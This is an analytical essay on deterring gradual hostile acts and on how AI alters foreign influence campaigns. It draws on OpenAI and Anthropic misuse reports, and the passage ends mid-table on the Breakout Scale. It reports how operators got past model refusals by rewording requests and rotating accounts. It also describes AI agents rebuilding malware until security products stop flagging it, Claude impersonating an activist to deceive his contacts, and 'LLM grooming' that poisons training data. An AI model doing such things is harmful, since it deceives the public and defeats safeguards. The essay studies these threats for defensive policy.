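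*Of Carrots and Sticks* (2021), a post on a trade-law blog, objected to threatening force at all. It called the threat "delusional" and argued for lasting sanctions relief in return for nuclear limits. In August 2024, Noronha's *Blocking the Breakout* was still urging American policymakers to work out how they might "identify, declare, and enforce" a red line. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and nine days later the United States did too. The highest enrichment level that inspectors had reported Iran producing was still 60 percent.

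The 90 percent line was therefore never tested, but the attacks may still make similar lines harder to use. Although neither attacker had promised to hold back while Iran stayed below 90 percent, other governments will have noticed that staying below it did not protect Iran.

### Berlin, Cuba and land grabs since 1918

Altman tested his theory on the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis, using declassified documents. In June 1948, after the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones of Germany, the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. A written agreement from 1945 guaranteed the Western powers three air corridors to the city, but no comparable agreement covered the ground routes. The Soviet Union exploited that gap without firing at anyone, and American troops could have reopened the roads only by risking a battle.

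The Western airlift used the same method against the Soviet Union, which could stop the planes only by attacking them. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Berlin Airlift's lessons for Taiwan* describes the airlift as a non-aggressive act that the Soviets found very hard to answer. The Soviets lifted the blockade in May 1949.

In Cuba, the weak point was verification. President John F. Kennedy warned in September 1962 that the gravest issues would arise if the Soviet Union placed offensive missiles on the island. The missiles were already on their way in secret, and an American spy plane photographed the sites only in October. Kennedy then had to compel the Soviet Union to remove missiles he had hoped to deter it from sending. His naval "quarantine", a blockade, stopped further deliveries without attacking the island, but work continued on the missiles already there. Getting them removed required the prospect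 of an American attack, a public promise not to invade Cuba, and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

Altman concludes that the outcome of a crisis need not depend on who is more willing to fight. States often compete instead to find ways of advancing without attacking. Berlin supports this strongly, but Cuba supports it less clearly because fear of war strongly influenced how that crisis ended.

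Altman also looked at every land grab since 1918 and found that two-thirds targeted a gray area, either an island between two states' main territories or a stretch of ambiguous border. He argues that a fait accompli in such a place is less likely to provoke war and therefore more likely to happen. But states also tend to have existing claims to places with unclear borders, so they might pick those places even if the defender's red lines were perfect.

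The record for islands is especially discouraging for defenders. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence in the 21st Century?* (Altman, 2018) counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only one, Argentina's invasion of the Falklands, led to war, and no third country ever fired a shot to defend the victim. But long campaigns are much rarer than single seizures. The data include only a few peacetime rivalries in which one state repeatedly took land from another, such as Germany's expansion in the 1930s and the dispute between Ecuador and Peru. The findings are therefore better evidence about how states choose a single opportunity to seize land than about how they carry out a series of seizures.

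### Small gas attacks before a large one

Syria's civil war provides a clearer sequence of small violations. On 20 August 2012, Obama said that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would be a red line for him and would change his calculus. He did not specify what he would do or how many weapons would count as "a whole bunch".

In April 2013 the White House told Congress that intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale, but said it needed firmer evidence. In June it announced that the agencies were highly confident, estimated that several attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, and promised more support for the opposition. On 21 August, a year and a day after Obama's red-line remark, rockets carrying sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The American government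 estimated that the attack killed 1,429 people.

Obama prepared air strikes but asked Congress to approve them first. Before it voted, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and Syria surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The threat had failed to deter a massacre, but it had helped to compel large-scale, though incomplete, disarmament. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine, which Syria could keep because it has ordinary industrial uses, and had used sarin again in 2017.

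The order of events doesn't prove that the Syrian government used the early attacks to test Obama. Its commanders may have wanted to clear particular neighbourhoods. Either way, the events of spring 2013 gave them evidence of how the United States would respond to a small attack. Writing as Russian troops massed near Ukraine, Altman and Powers (2022) warn in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can ignore a red line, although they do not think governments should stop drawing them. Ignoring a line looks safer after a few small violations have gone unpunished.

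### If one more never matters, where should a defender stop?

Obama could have replaced "a whole bunch" with a number, but a threshold of fifty deaths would have made an attack that killed forty-nine look acceptable. Philosophers call the underlying problem the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain to something that is not a heap does not make it one. Applying that rule repeatedly leads to the conclusion that a million grains are not a heap either.

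The port government faces the same argument. One fake account is not enough reason to expel a diplomat, and if a given number of accounts is not enough, adding one more cannot make it enough. It seems to follow that forty thousand accounts are not enough either. That conclusion is absurd, so the rule about adding one more must be wrong, but philosophers disagree about how. Timothy Williamson argues that grains become a heap at an exact number, but that we cannot know the number. Others think that being a heap is a matter of degree, so the rule is very nearly true at each step and its tiny errors add up.

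Under both views, the government can say that forty thousand accounts are too many without identifying which account made the difference. This justifies setting a limit but does not help the government choose one. If it acts at the hundred-and-first account, the neighbour will ask why it accepted the hundredth, and so will allies who are reluctant to join in.

Domestic law gets round this problem by imposing a limit. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50, but a speed limit of 50 can work because police and courts enforce it routinely and drivers cannot renegotiate it. No court routinely enforces limits between the port government and its neighbour, so the government has to decide each time whether enforcing its threshold is worth the trouble. Maass's model shows why it will often decide that it isn't.

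Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) offers a partial solution. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. The booth was a good meeting place only because each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling thought that limits in war could hold for the same reason. In the Korean War, American bombers generally stopped at the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, although there were valuable targets on the other side. A rule of "no gas" is easier to keep than one of "a little gas", because the two sides would have to agree on how much gas to allow, where and against whom.

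A side that is giving ground also needs a conspicuous limit. If it stops at a point nobody would have picked out beforehand, its opponent has no reason to think it will hold there. If it stops at a conspicuous limit, the opponent is more likely to believe it will retreat no further, because both sides can see why it stopped there.

A limit like "no gas" avoids the sorites argument because the defender responds to an act that either happened or did not, and no longer has to work out how much is too much. Influence operations offer few limits of this kind, though. "No fake accounts" is just as simple, but foreign governments run fake accounts all the time, so the port government would have to enforce the rule on its first day or let it lapse. People soon stop expecting others to respect a limit that they routinely see broken. In other cases a conspicuous limit may exist but be crossed too late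 for a response to help, as with a nuclear test.

Some governments deliberately keep their limits vague. An opponent that can't tell what will trigger a response may avoid going near the limit, and the government can overlook a trivial breach without breaking its word. This works best against a cautious opponent for whom each mistake has serious consequences. But the operators of forty fake accounts can open ten more with little risk and see whether the government responds. If it doesn't, the vagueness has gained the government very little.

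### Soldiers as a tripwire

A military tripwire addresses both the lack of a clear limit and the temptation to let a small step pass. An attacker can occupy an empty island overnight without hurting anyone. If twenty of the defender's soldiers live there, the attacker has to capture or kill them, which makes the act conspicuous however small the island is. Their deaths are then supposed to force the defender to respond. Schelling wrote "Bluntly, they can die" about the 7,000 American troops in West Berlin, who were part of a Cold War garrison in Europe meant to work this way.

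Altman considers tripwires often the best tool against faits accomplis, and cites West Berlin as the precedent. He calls the absence of Japanese troops on the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, a serious vulnerability. But he cautions that putting troops on disputed land can itself be a provocation, that allied troops may not be enough, and that stationing American troops may not be worth the risk. He finds that challengers since 1945 have increasingly chosen places without garrisons. This fits his argument, but it also suggests that challengers may respond to a garrison by targeting an undefended place nearby.

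In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast (2021) argue that tripwire forces, which they define as forces too small to shift the local balance of power, add little to deterrence. They say the defender's public may not demand war when such a force is lost, and even an attacker that expects war may think it can seize the territory and dig in before reinforcements arrive. Their evidence comes mainly from cases in Korea and Belgium.

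In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of South Korea. Stalin first asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim said up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September, North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. American officials privately called this presence a "trip-wire". In April 1950 Stalin approved the invasion, telling Kim it had to be quick so the Americans would not have time to organise strong resistance.

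The United States did intervene, and the Korean War lasted three years. The tripwire still failed to deter the attack, because Stalin had bet that any American response would come too late. This is the best evidence for Reiter and Poast's second argument. It is weaker evidence about troop numbers, since much else changed between Stalin's two decisions. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Communists won the civil war in China that autumn. Reiter and Poast do not say that the withdrawal was enough to cause the invasion.

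Reiter and Poast make a plausible but untestable argument about Belgium in 1914, where Britain had no troops before the war. German generals largely expected Britain to fight, but not in time to save Belgium, so Reiter and Poast conclude that a token British force would not have deterred them. A larger force might have, because the German plan depended on taking the fortress city of Liège at once. The Belgian chief of staff thought Liège needed 60,000 defenders, but it had 25,000.

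The evidence from West Berlin weakens the case for tripwires more, because it casts doubt on their best-known success. Soviet and East German archives contain no sign that Stalin or Nikita Khrushchev planned to invade the city. In 1961 Soviet bloc officials discussed closing the border and whether they could deter NATO from interfering. Perhaps nobody proposed an invasion because the garrison made it too obviously dangerous. The archives can't rule that out, but without evidence of a planned invasion, West Berlin is weak proof that a tripwire worked.

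Reiter and Poast want governments to deploy enough troops to change the outcome of a battle, or else to reconsider the commitment. They are recommending deterrence by denial rather than by threat. But Breaking Defense's *Fast Deployments Deter Better Than Bases* cites research in which permanent deployments had little effect on deterrence, and favours forces that can arrive quickly.

### Do soldiers' deaths create pressure to fight?

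Several attacks on American forces did not provoke the expected outrage. German submarines attacked two American destroyers in October 1941 and killed 126 sailors. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. After deadly attacks on American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew its forces. An attacker who knows these cases may even hope that killing a few soldiers will drive the rest out.

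Political scientists Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave tested the public's reaction in an experiment, which they describe in a 2018 article on the website Good Authority. They recruited 1,200 people online and showed them five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 details of each scenario, including the number of American troops in the victim's country, and measured how each detail changed support for intervention.

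| Detail of the scenario | Compared with | Approximate change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops present | No troops | +3 |
| Tens of thousands of American troops present | No troops | +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | +5 |
| UN Security Council approval | No approval | +5 |
| Even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 |
| Success unlikely | Almost certain success | −15 |
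| Several thousand American casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 |
| More than 10,000 American casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 |

The presence of American troops mattered much less than the chances of winning and the expected losses. A few thousand troops had about the same small effect as tens of thousands. The scenarios also did not include an attack on those troops, the part that matters most to Schelling's argument.

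*Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) reported two experiments that included attacks on American troops. The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern fitted a desire for revenge better than concern for the country's reputation. In *The tripwire effect*, Musgrave and Ward (2023) also ran experiments and concluded that the effect is "at best, far weaker" than many analysts and policymakers assume. Other surveys that Reiter and Poast review found somewhat stronger effects. When a president threatened to push out an invader and then did nothing, Michael Tomz's respondents disapproved more strongly if 20 Americans had died in the first fighting.

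These experiments show that a government can't count on public outrage over soldiers' deaths to make its response automatic. People may react less to hypothetical deaths than to real ones, though, and a survey would miss the anger that a president who wants a war can stir up. Deterrence also depends on how the attacker expects the public to react, which none of the experiments measured.

Governments may not want a tripwire to trigger a response automatically. Reiter (2025), in *Tripwire Force Deployments*, finds that the Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations did not station small forces in Europe to commit themselves to fight. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American leaders saw that soldiers' deaths might draw them into an unwanted war, so they took steps to make such deaths less likely.

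### What could replace troops in a public debate?

To overcome a garrison, an attacker must do visible harm that is easy to attribute. An influence campaign can avoid visible harm and hide who is responsible. This may be one reason why, as RAND researchers observe, deterring subversion has received much less study than deterring armed conflict. They studied how American ground forces in Europe might help deter subversion. Soldiers may discourage the armed groups that sometimes accompany it, but they cannot keep a fake newspaper from reaching voters.

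One substitute would work like the soldiers on the empty island, by forcing the neighbour to commit an obvious offence in order to carry out a quiet act. If a consultation accepted only verified residents, the neighbour would have to steal thousands of real identities to flood it. That is a crime with victims who can complain, so any attempt would be easier to recognise and condemn.

A law could take the decision to stay silent away from ministers by requiring an independent commission to investigate whenever it found specified signs of foreign coordination, and to publish its evidence within ten days. A minister who feared a quarrel with the neighbour could not suppress the findings. Several allied governments could also agree in advance to respond together to a confirmed operation against any of them. This would serve part of the purpose of a multinational garrison by involving countries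 that might otherwise stay out.

Automatic punishment is much riskier, because the evidence for an influence operation is seldom as good as the evidence for an invasion. Suppose a detection system flags nine in ten foreign campaigns and wrongly flags one in ten bursts of genuine domestic activity. If ten of every hundred bursts of activity are foreign campaigns, the system will flag nine of them, along with nine groups of ordinary citizens. A government that imposed sanctions after every alarm would be wrong half the time. A third party could also set off a crisis between the two countries by imitating the neighbour's fake accounts.

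False alarms cause injustice and also weaken deterrence, because a neighbour that may be penalised anyway has less reason to hold back. Let p be the chance that the neighbour suffers a penalty if it runs a campaign, and q the chance that it suffers one if it does nothing. A neighbour that weighs gains against penalties will hold back only if (p − q) times the penalty exceeds the gain. With p at 0.5 and no false alarms, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain. If q rises to 0.3, it has to be more than five times the gain.

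The damage from a mistake also depends on whether the defender can undo it. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that inspectors later found Iraq had abandoned years before. A commission can correct a mistaken finding, though with some damage to its reputation, and a platform can restore an account. Expelling diplomats and freezing assets are harder to undo, particularly if the neighbour has already retaliated. The port government could therefore bind itself to investigate and publish its findings but leave punishment to ministers. That would limit the harm from errors, but the neighbour would still have reason to hope that ministers would not act on the commission's report.

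## What does AI change about influence campaigns?

Small hostile acts were hard to deter even when people did all the work. Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run its fake Twitter accounts in 2016, and a defender would have had as much trouble setting a limit on those accounts as on ones run by AI. AI could make the problem worse by cutting the cost of each attempt, producing text and personas that do not repeat, tailoring messages to small groups, helping operators adjust faster after exposure, and making it easier to find out what a defender tolerates. Investigators have seen operators use AI to cut costs and to vary and tailor their text. The evidence for faster adjustment comes mainly from hacking, and automated testing of a government's tolerance is still a prediction.

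Most of this evidence comes from two AI companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). Both publish reports on users they ban and can see what those users typed, but the reports have gaps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable rather than typical cases, and none of its influence cases involved the company's most capable models. Neither company can see an operation that runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use on their own computers.

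### What AI did and what people did

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Staff at a private Chinese technology company, apparently working for provincial governments, seem to have run one group. They posed as Americans on X and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. ChatGPT wrote their comments and made images, which they posted with links to genuine news stories. The other group produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs, with instructions to show President Trump but never Xi Jinping. People chose the subjects, ran the accounts and studied how Facebook enforces its rules, and they used ChatGPT to edit their reports on this work.

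The deception was in who was posting, and the complaints about electricity bills may have been true. OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting worries many Americans already had. OpenAI relies on data centres and has an interest in how the public sees opposition to them, but it also reported that hardly anyone engaged with the posts. It could not explain why the operators had used an American model. A Chinese strategy it had described in February favoured Chinese open-weight models run locally, so operators who follow that strategy would not appear in OpenAI's reports.

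A fake institute that OpenAI exposed in August depended even less on AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The institute's website published an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia, alongside what looked like serious academic work. OpenAI checked 36 articles and found 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One presented an Australian food chemist as an expert on migration. Another referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", probably because someone had machine-translated a Slavic text about the "traffic-light" coalition. The site also claimed at least three current or former experts from an American think tank. None of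 them had heard of the institute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

The most elaborate case appears in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October. Operators in Russia used an invented leader, Mia Clark, to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees did their research in good faith and wrote much of what the centre published.

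The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for forged recordings. In one recording, a voice presented as that of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulted Ecuadorians. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes another that circulated during protests in Bolivia in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to shut off the water to La Paz, which the government had to deny. The operators also impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events they could use as anti-Ukrainian propaganda, according to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With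 Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*.

OpenAI's October report also covers an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen online outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operation used ChatGPT to improve drafts, prepare pitches to editors and write batches of social media comments. Johnson reports that OpenAI thought the work looked like a commercial firm for hire's, but did not name a firm.

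Antoniuk reports that OpenAI said the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". OpenAI rated the reach of these two operations, which relied on hired researchers and real editors, far higher than that of the comments about data centres. These cases are too few to establish that AI-written posts fail, but they suggest that operators have more trouble finding a channel people trust than producing text, and that AI has helped much less with finding such a channel.

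### Cheaper attempts

Operators already use AI to cut their costs. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency, LKM Company, used one Claude account to supply about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that generated at least 300 false news stories, in fixed batches, to support the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work.

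With AI, influence campaigns need fewer managers as well as fewer writers. In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker supplied a local radio station with stories that favoured Russia and attacked France. The same person used Claude to write employment contracts requiring loyalty to Russia, score employees' articles and recommend whom to dismiss. Three Iranian state propaganda bodies used Claude to draft doctrine manuals and campaign plans, work that Anthropic thinks would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office.

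Lower costs weaken deterrence because they make operations worth trying even when they are unlikely to succeed. Suppose an operation is worth 50 to the attacker if it works but has a one in a hundred chance of working, so its expected gain is 0.5. If it costs 1, the attacker won't try it, and the defender doesn't have to do anything. If AI cuts the cost to 0.1, the attacker will go ahead unless the defender's threats are credible enough to make it expect a penalty of more than 0.4.

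AI makes text easier to produce, but it doesn't make every part of an operation easier. The Central African station already had an FM frequency and an audience. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, set it up in 2017, according to investigators cited by Anthropic. An operator without such a station can produce just as many scripts but has nowhere comparable to broadcast them.

### Text and personas that do not repeat

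Investigators have often caught fake accounts because their activity was too similar to be independent. According to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), AI accounts can avoid those matches by varying their slang, photographs and posting times. Operators already do some of this. A Kenyan operator asked Claude for batches of fifty tweets that would read like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. LKM had the same news stories rewritten with opposite political slants for different audiences. Other operators told the model to remove patterns typical of AI writing.

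Varying the wording doesn't hide every sign of coordination. LKM's sites used the same hosting, and on 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about the Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Another operation, which Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, had about 300 fake influencer accounts. On one day in June 2026, accounts in its campaign posted near-identical graphics. Investigators caught these operations, but nobody knows how many others varied their output well enough to escape detection.

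Variation also makes a red line harder to enforce. If the six hundred messages to the journalist in the port case had been identical, anyone could have seen that they belonged together. Because they differ, the government has to prove that they were coordinated before it can treat them as one large act rather than six hundred small ones.

### Messages for small groups

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company, used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records and targeted divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It also managed about a thousand fake accounts. Anthropic found that the company had tried to win a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but found no evidence that it succeeded.

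An operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, tailored its messages to individuals. The operators had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. The operators analysed 51,944 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran.

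Campaigns are therefore using tailoring, at least to choose targets and write to them. Neither case shows that it changed anyone's vote or opinion. Language models have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies, as Schroeder and colleagues note, but the participants had agreed to take part, and no friends or rival campaigns interrupted them.

Tailored messages create a problem for a defender even if they persuade poorly. When the neighbour sends every voter the same message, journalists can print it and ministers can rebut it. But if dockworkers, lorry drivers and shopkeepers each get a different message, people outside a group may never learn what that group was told, so public anger at the campaign as a whole has less chance to build.

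### Adjusting after exposure

The clearest case of automated adjustment comes from espionage. A Russian-linked hacking group used Claude in attacks on Ukrainian and European government, military and diplomatic targets. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware. When a product did, the agents rebuilt the malware and checked again until nothing flagged it. People still chose the targets and revised the instructions. Anthropic concluded that a defender's new detection rule, which once slowed attackers down, may now delay them very little.

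No influence operation in the 2026 reports adjusted itself in this way, though operators made similar changes by hand. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. When Claude refused to write parts of a defamatory dossier for the Malaysian platform, the operators reworded their requests and kept building. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service.

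A propagandist could automate part of this work, because an account's removal is as clear a signal as a malware alert. A program could notice the removal and open a replacement within minutes, but rebuilding what the account had built up would be harder. If the port city's platform removed a persona that had spent five months discussing school buses, its replacement would start with no friends and no history. Exposure should therefore still hurt operations that depend on trust, more than those that depend on volume.

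### Probing what a defender tolerates

Schelling's child edged into the water to see when the parent would object. An AI agent could test limits in the same way, trying thousands of small variations and keeping those that go unpunished. The operators of the data-centre campaign planned repeated tests of topics, formats and audiences, and tried to anticipate how platforms would enforce their rules. But these were human operators testing what Facebook would allow, and their reports do not describe tests of how a government would respond.

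A failed act of sabotage at Leipzig airport in Germany in early August 2026 has prompted the argument that AI could also help states test governments. The investigative outlet The Insider published allegations about the people behind the operation, including one who handled a "dud drone". *From Human Proxies to Autonomous Adaptation*, an October commentary by Ahana Datta Fasel for the British defence institute RUSI, links the attack to Russian military intelligence. It describes a pattern in which Russia increasingly uses untrained, replaceable operatives and seems willing to let others discover its involvement. Proof that Russia was responsible does not settle how NATO should respond, and Russia can exploit the allies' disagreements about that.

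Datta Fasel connects this pattern to the self-repairing malware that Anthropic found. If agents can adjust after each failure, a state could keep probing many targets without paying experts to redesign every attempt. The agents would not need to understand the politics, since officials would decide how to use the results.

This is a forecast. The RUSI commentary says there is "no evidence that Russia is already using autonomous agents" to run a coordinated campaign to manipulate NATO's response thresholds. It also doesn't report that the Leipzig saboteurs used AI. The Leipzig incident is evidence that Russia probes with cheap, replaceable people, and the malware is evidence that agents can adapt to technical defences. Nobody has yet documented a state combining this kind of probing with adaptive agents.

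Doing so is also difficult in practice. Malware agents learn quickly because security products respond quickly and fairly clearly. Platform filters provide nearly as good feedback. If a platform removes 5 percent of one kind of post and 10 percent of another, an operator would need a little over four hundred posts of each kind to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards, and AI makes that many posts cheap to produce. Governments respond far less often. The port case involved only six acts in six months, and the foreign ministry's question about the lorries could have meant irritation or the start of a case for sanctions. More computing power won't make a cabinet respond more often or more clearly. AI is therefore likely to learn the limits of automated defences well before it learns the limits of political ones.

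### AI swarms

Schroeder and 21 colleagues argued in the journal Science in January 2026 that these abilities will combine. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five features. The table compares these features with the closest cases from Anthropic's report.

| Feature of a swarm | Closest case | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | The Iranian exile operation's shared agent kept memory files between sessions | Independence from people, since a committee approved content |
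| Shared goals, with varied tone and content | LKM's sites rewrote stories for different audiences | Convincing variation, since some articles were almost identical |
| Real-time adaptation | The imitation activist replied to his contacts as they wrote | Any sign that many accounts adjusted together to what worked |
| Little human oversight | The Bangladeshi program ran largely by itself | Adaptation, since it repeated a fixed routine |
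| Use across platforms | The Emirati operation ran on several social networks | Independence from people, since one person managed every strand |

None of these operations clearly had all five features, though the Iranian exile group came closest. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Gary Marcus, one of the 22 researchers, sees early signs of swarms elsewhere. He points to Doublespeed, an American start-up that advertises control of thousands of social accounts. He also cites papers released by a Vanderbilt University institute, which appear to be leaked corporate documents and describe a system called GoLaxy built on data harvesting and AI personas. Advertisements and planning papers are stronger evidence that people want to build such systems than of how well the systems work.

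The swarm argument depends heavily on false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to think, and they reasonably give more weight to several independent opinions than to one. Suppose a resident of the port city thinks each independent local who warns of job losses doubles the odds that the warning is true. Five such people multiply the odds by 32. If one operator controls all five and would have posted the warning whether or not it was true, their posts are no evidence, so the odds should not change. A resident who mistakes them for independent locals would overestimate the odds by a factor of 32 without believing anything implausible.

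Older bot networks tried to create the same impression, but a swarm could do it in several communities at once, with accounts suited to each. A conservative fishing forum and a left-wing students' group might both appear to have turned against the port law for their own reasons. Schroeder and colleagues expect this apparent agreement across political divides to be especially persuasive. They say it may happen where platforms reward engagement and do little to check who is posting, and that people might respond by moving to smaller groups or relying more on established news outlets.

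Swarms could also plant material for chatbots to repeat, a practice called LLM grooming. Operators publish the same false claims across many websites so that programs collecting training data for language models will pick them up. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network as evidence that this is already happening. The network copies articles across hundreds of web addresses, but its sites are awkward to use and get few visitors, so the articles are probably aimed mainly at software. This is good evidence of what the operators intend, but not of how often chatbots repeat the claims, which will vary with how each company filters its data.

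Schroeder and colleagues also predict that a swarm could harass a politician or journalist with abuse that adapts to each reply. The target might leave public life before anyone could establish that the abuse was coordinated, and later retaliation may not reverse a resignation any more than it would a changed mind. They also suggest that some attackers would welcome exposure, because news of a fake campaign makes people doubt genuine ones. A government that publishes its evidence may therefore give such an attacker part of what it wanted.

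### Speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer gives a reason to doubt that new technology transforms subversion. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argues that improving a subversive operation's speed, intensity or control tends to make the other two worse. Speed is how soon the operation takes effect, intensity is how much effect it has, and control is how much the attacker can determine what happens. An attacker who works secretly through other people's systems or groups needs time to learn how they work, larger effects make discovery more likely, and haste leads to mistakes.

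Maschmeyer developed the argument to explain why cyber operations often disappoint, drawing on Russian attacks against Ukraine. In 2015 hackers who had spent months inside the networks of Ukrainian electricity companies cut off power for only a few hours. In 2017 the destructive NotPetya malware did far more damage, but spread well beyond Ukraine and hit Russian companies too. Influence operations work through communities and news outlets instead of computer networks, but they face similar limits. Whoever runs a persona has to learn how a group talks before steering it, and a rumour can change as people repeat it.

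AI has loosened the limit on speed more than any other limit on influence campaigns, but only for producing content. LKM registered the addresses for its sites within ten weeks, and Claude could fill them as fast as the operators wanted. Building trust still took time. The Burke Institute's website was eighteen months old when OpenAI exposed it, and it had attracted only a small following. Agents that keep thousands of conversations going around the clock could build trust in more places at once, but they can't give a new account five months of history with its neighbours.

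AI makes an influence campaign easier to control in some ways and harder in others. The Emirati operator used one doctrine file to give Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions, which is more consistency than most managers get from hired writers. Replacing writers with software also leaves fewer people who might tell friends about the work. But an operator who uses a commercial model depends on a foreign company that can read the work, refuse it and close the account. Claude refused a request to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, which was meant to make security forces target them. The Russians who ran the Social Research Center used ChatGPT to write up their pay scales and hiring decisions, and those reports helped OpenAI work out that they controlled the center. Operators can avoid this supervision by using an open-weight model, but they still face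 the risk, raised by Schroeder and colleagues, that a large group of interacting agents will drift away from its instructions.

AI has changed intensity least. The forged recording about La Paz's water had a visible effect, but it also drew an official denial, and OpenAI then exposed the campaign behind it. That fits Maschmeyer's expectation that stronger effects attract more attention. A gradual campaign avoids this attention by keeping every act weak, and AI makes up for the weakness by increasing the number of acts.

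Running so many sites also raises the risk of discovery. Suppose each of 70 fake news sites has a 2 percent chance of exposure in any month, independently of the others. Investigators would then have about a 76 percent chance of finding at least one that month. If the sites share an operator, a host and an AI account, as LKM's did, finding one can lead investigators to the rest. Keeping the sites separate would limit the damage but use up much of the time and money that AI had saved.

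## How much harm can small influence operations add up to?

AI lets an operator make up for weak acts by carrying out more of them, but this works only if the acts have a meaningful combined effect. A government that forbids interference "affecting the outcome of an election" can enforce that red line only if someone can measure the effect. Its threats must also be roughly proportionate to the harm to be credible. Nobody would believe a threat from the port government to freeze a state company's assets over articles that changed no one's mind.

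An operation's output, such as the fake newspaper's articles in the port case, is easiest to count. Its reach, the number of people who see those articles, is harder to establish. Some readers may come to believe that the port law will destroy nine thousand jobs, and that belief may or may not change an outcome, such as the September vote.

Influence operations often post a lot but reach few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a banned user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who used ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations". According to one report, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts, or fewer than three in a thousand, had received more than 300 shares or comments.

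The number of people an operation reaches is weak evidence of how many it persuades. News outlets reported that as many as 126 million Americans could have seen Facebook posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency between 2015 and 2017. Nimmo (2020) points out in *The Breakout Scale* that this figure leaves out every other platform and how often each person saw the posts. It confirms that the operation was large, but not that it had much effect.

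Even a visible outcome can be hard to judge. In May 2016 the agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston from some 5,500 miles away and encouraged one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo first considered this a success but later doubted it, because outsiders don't know whether the agency wanted a turnout or a fight.

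### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo, who later became an investigator at OpenAI, proposed tracking whether an operation's content spreads from where the operators planted it into new communities, which researchers can observe while the operation is running. His scale has six categories, and an operation can move up or down over time.

| Category | What has happened | Nimmo's example | 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
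| 1 | Content stays in one community on one platform | 15,000 tweets attacking Polish protesters in 2017, which died out within hours | Chinese comments and cartoons about American tariffs |
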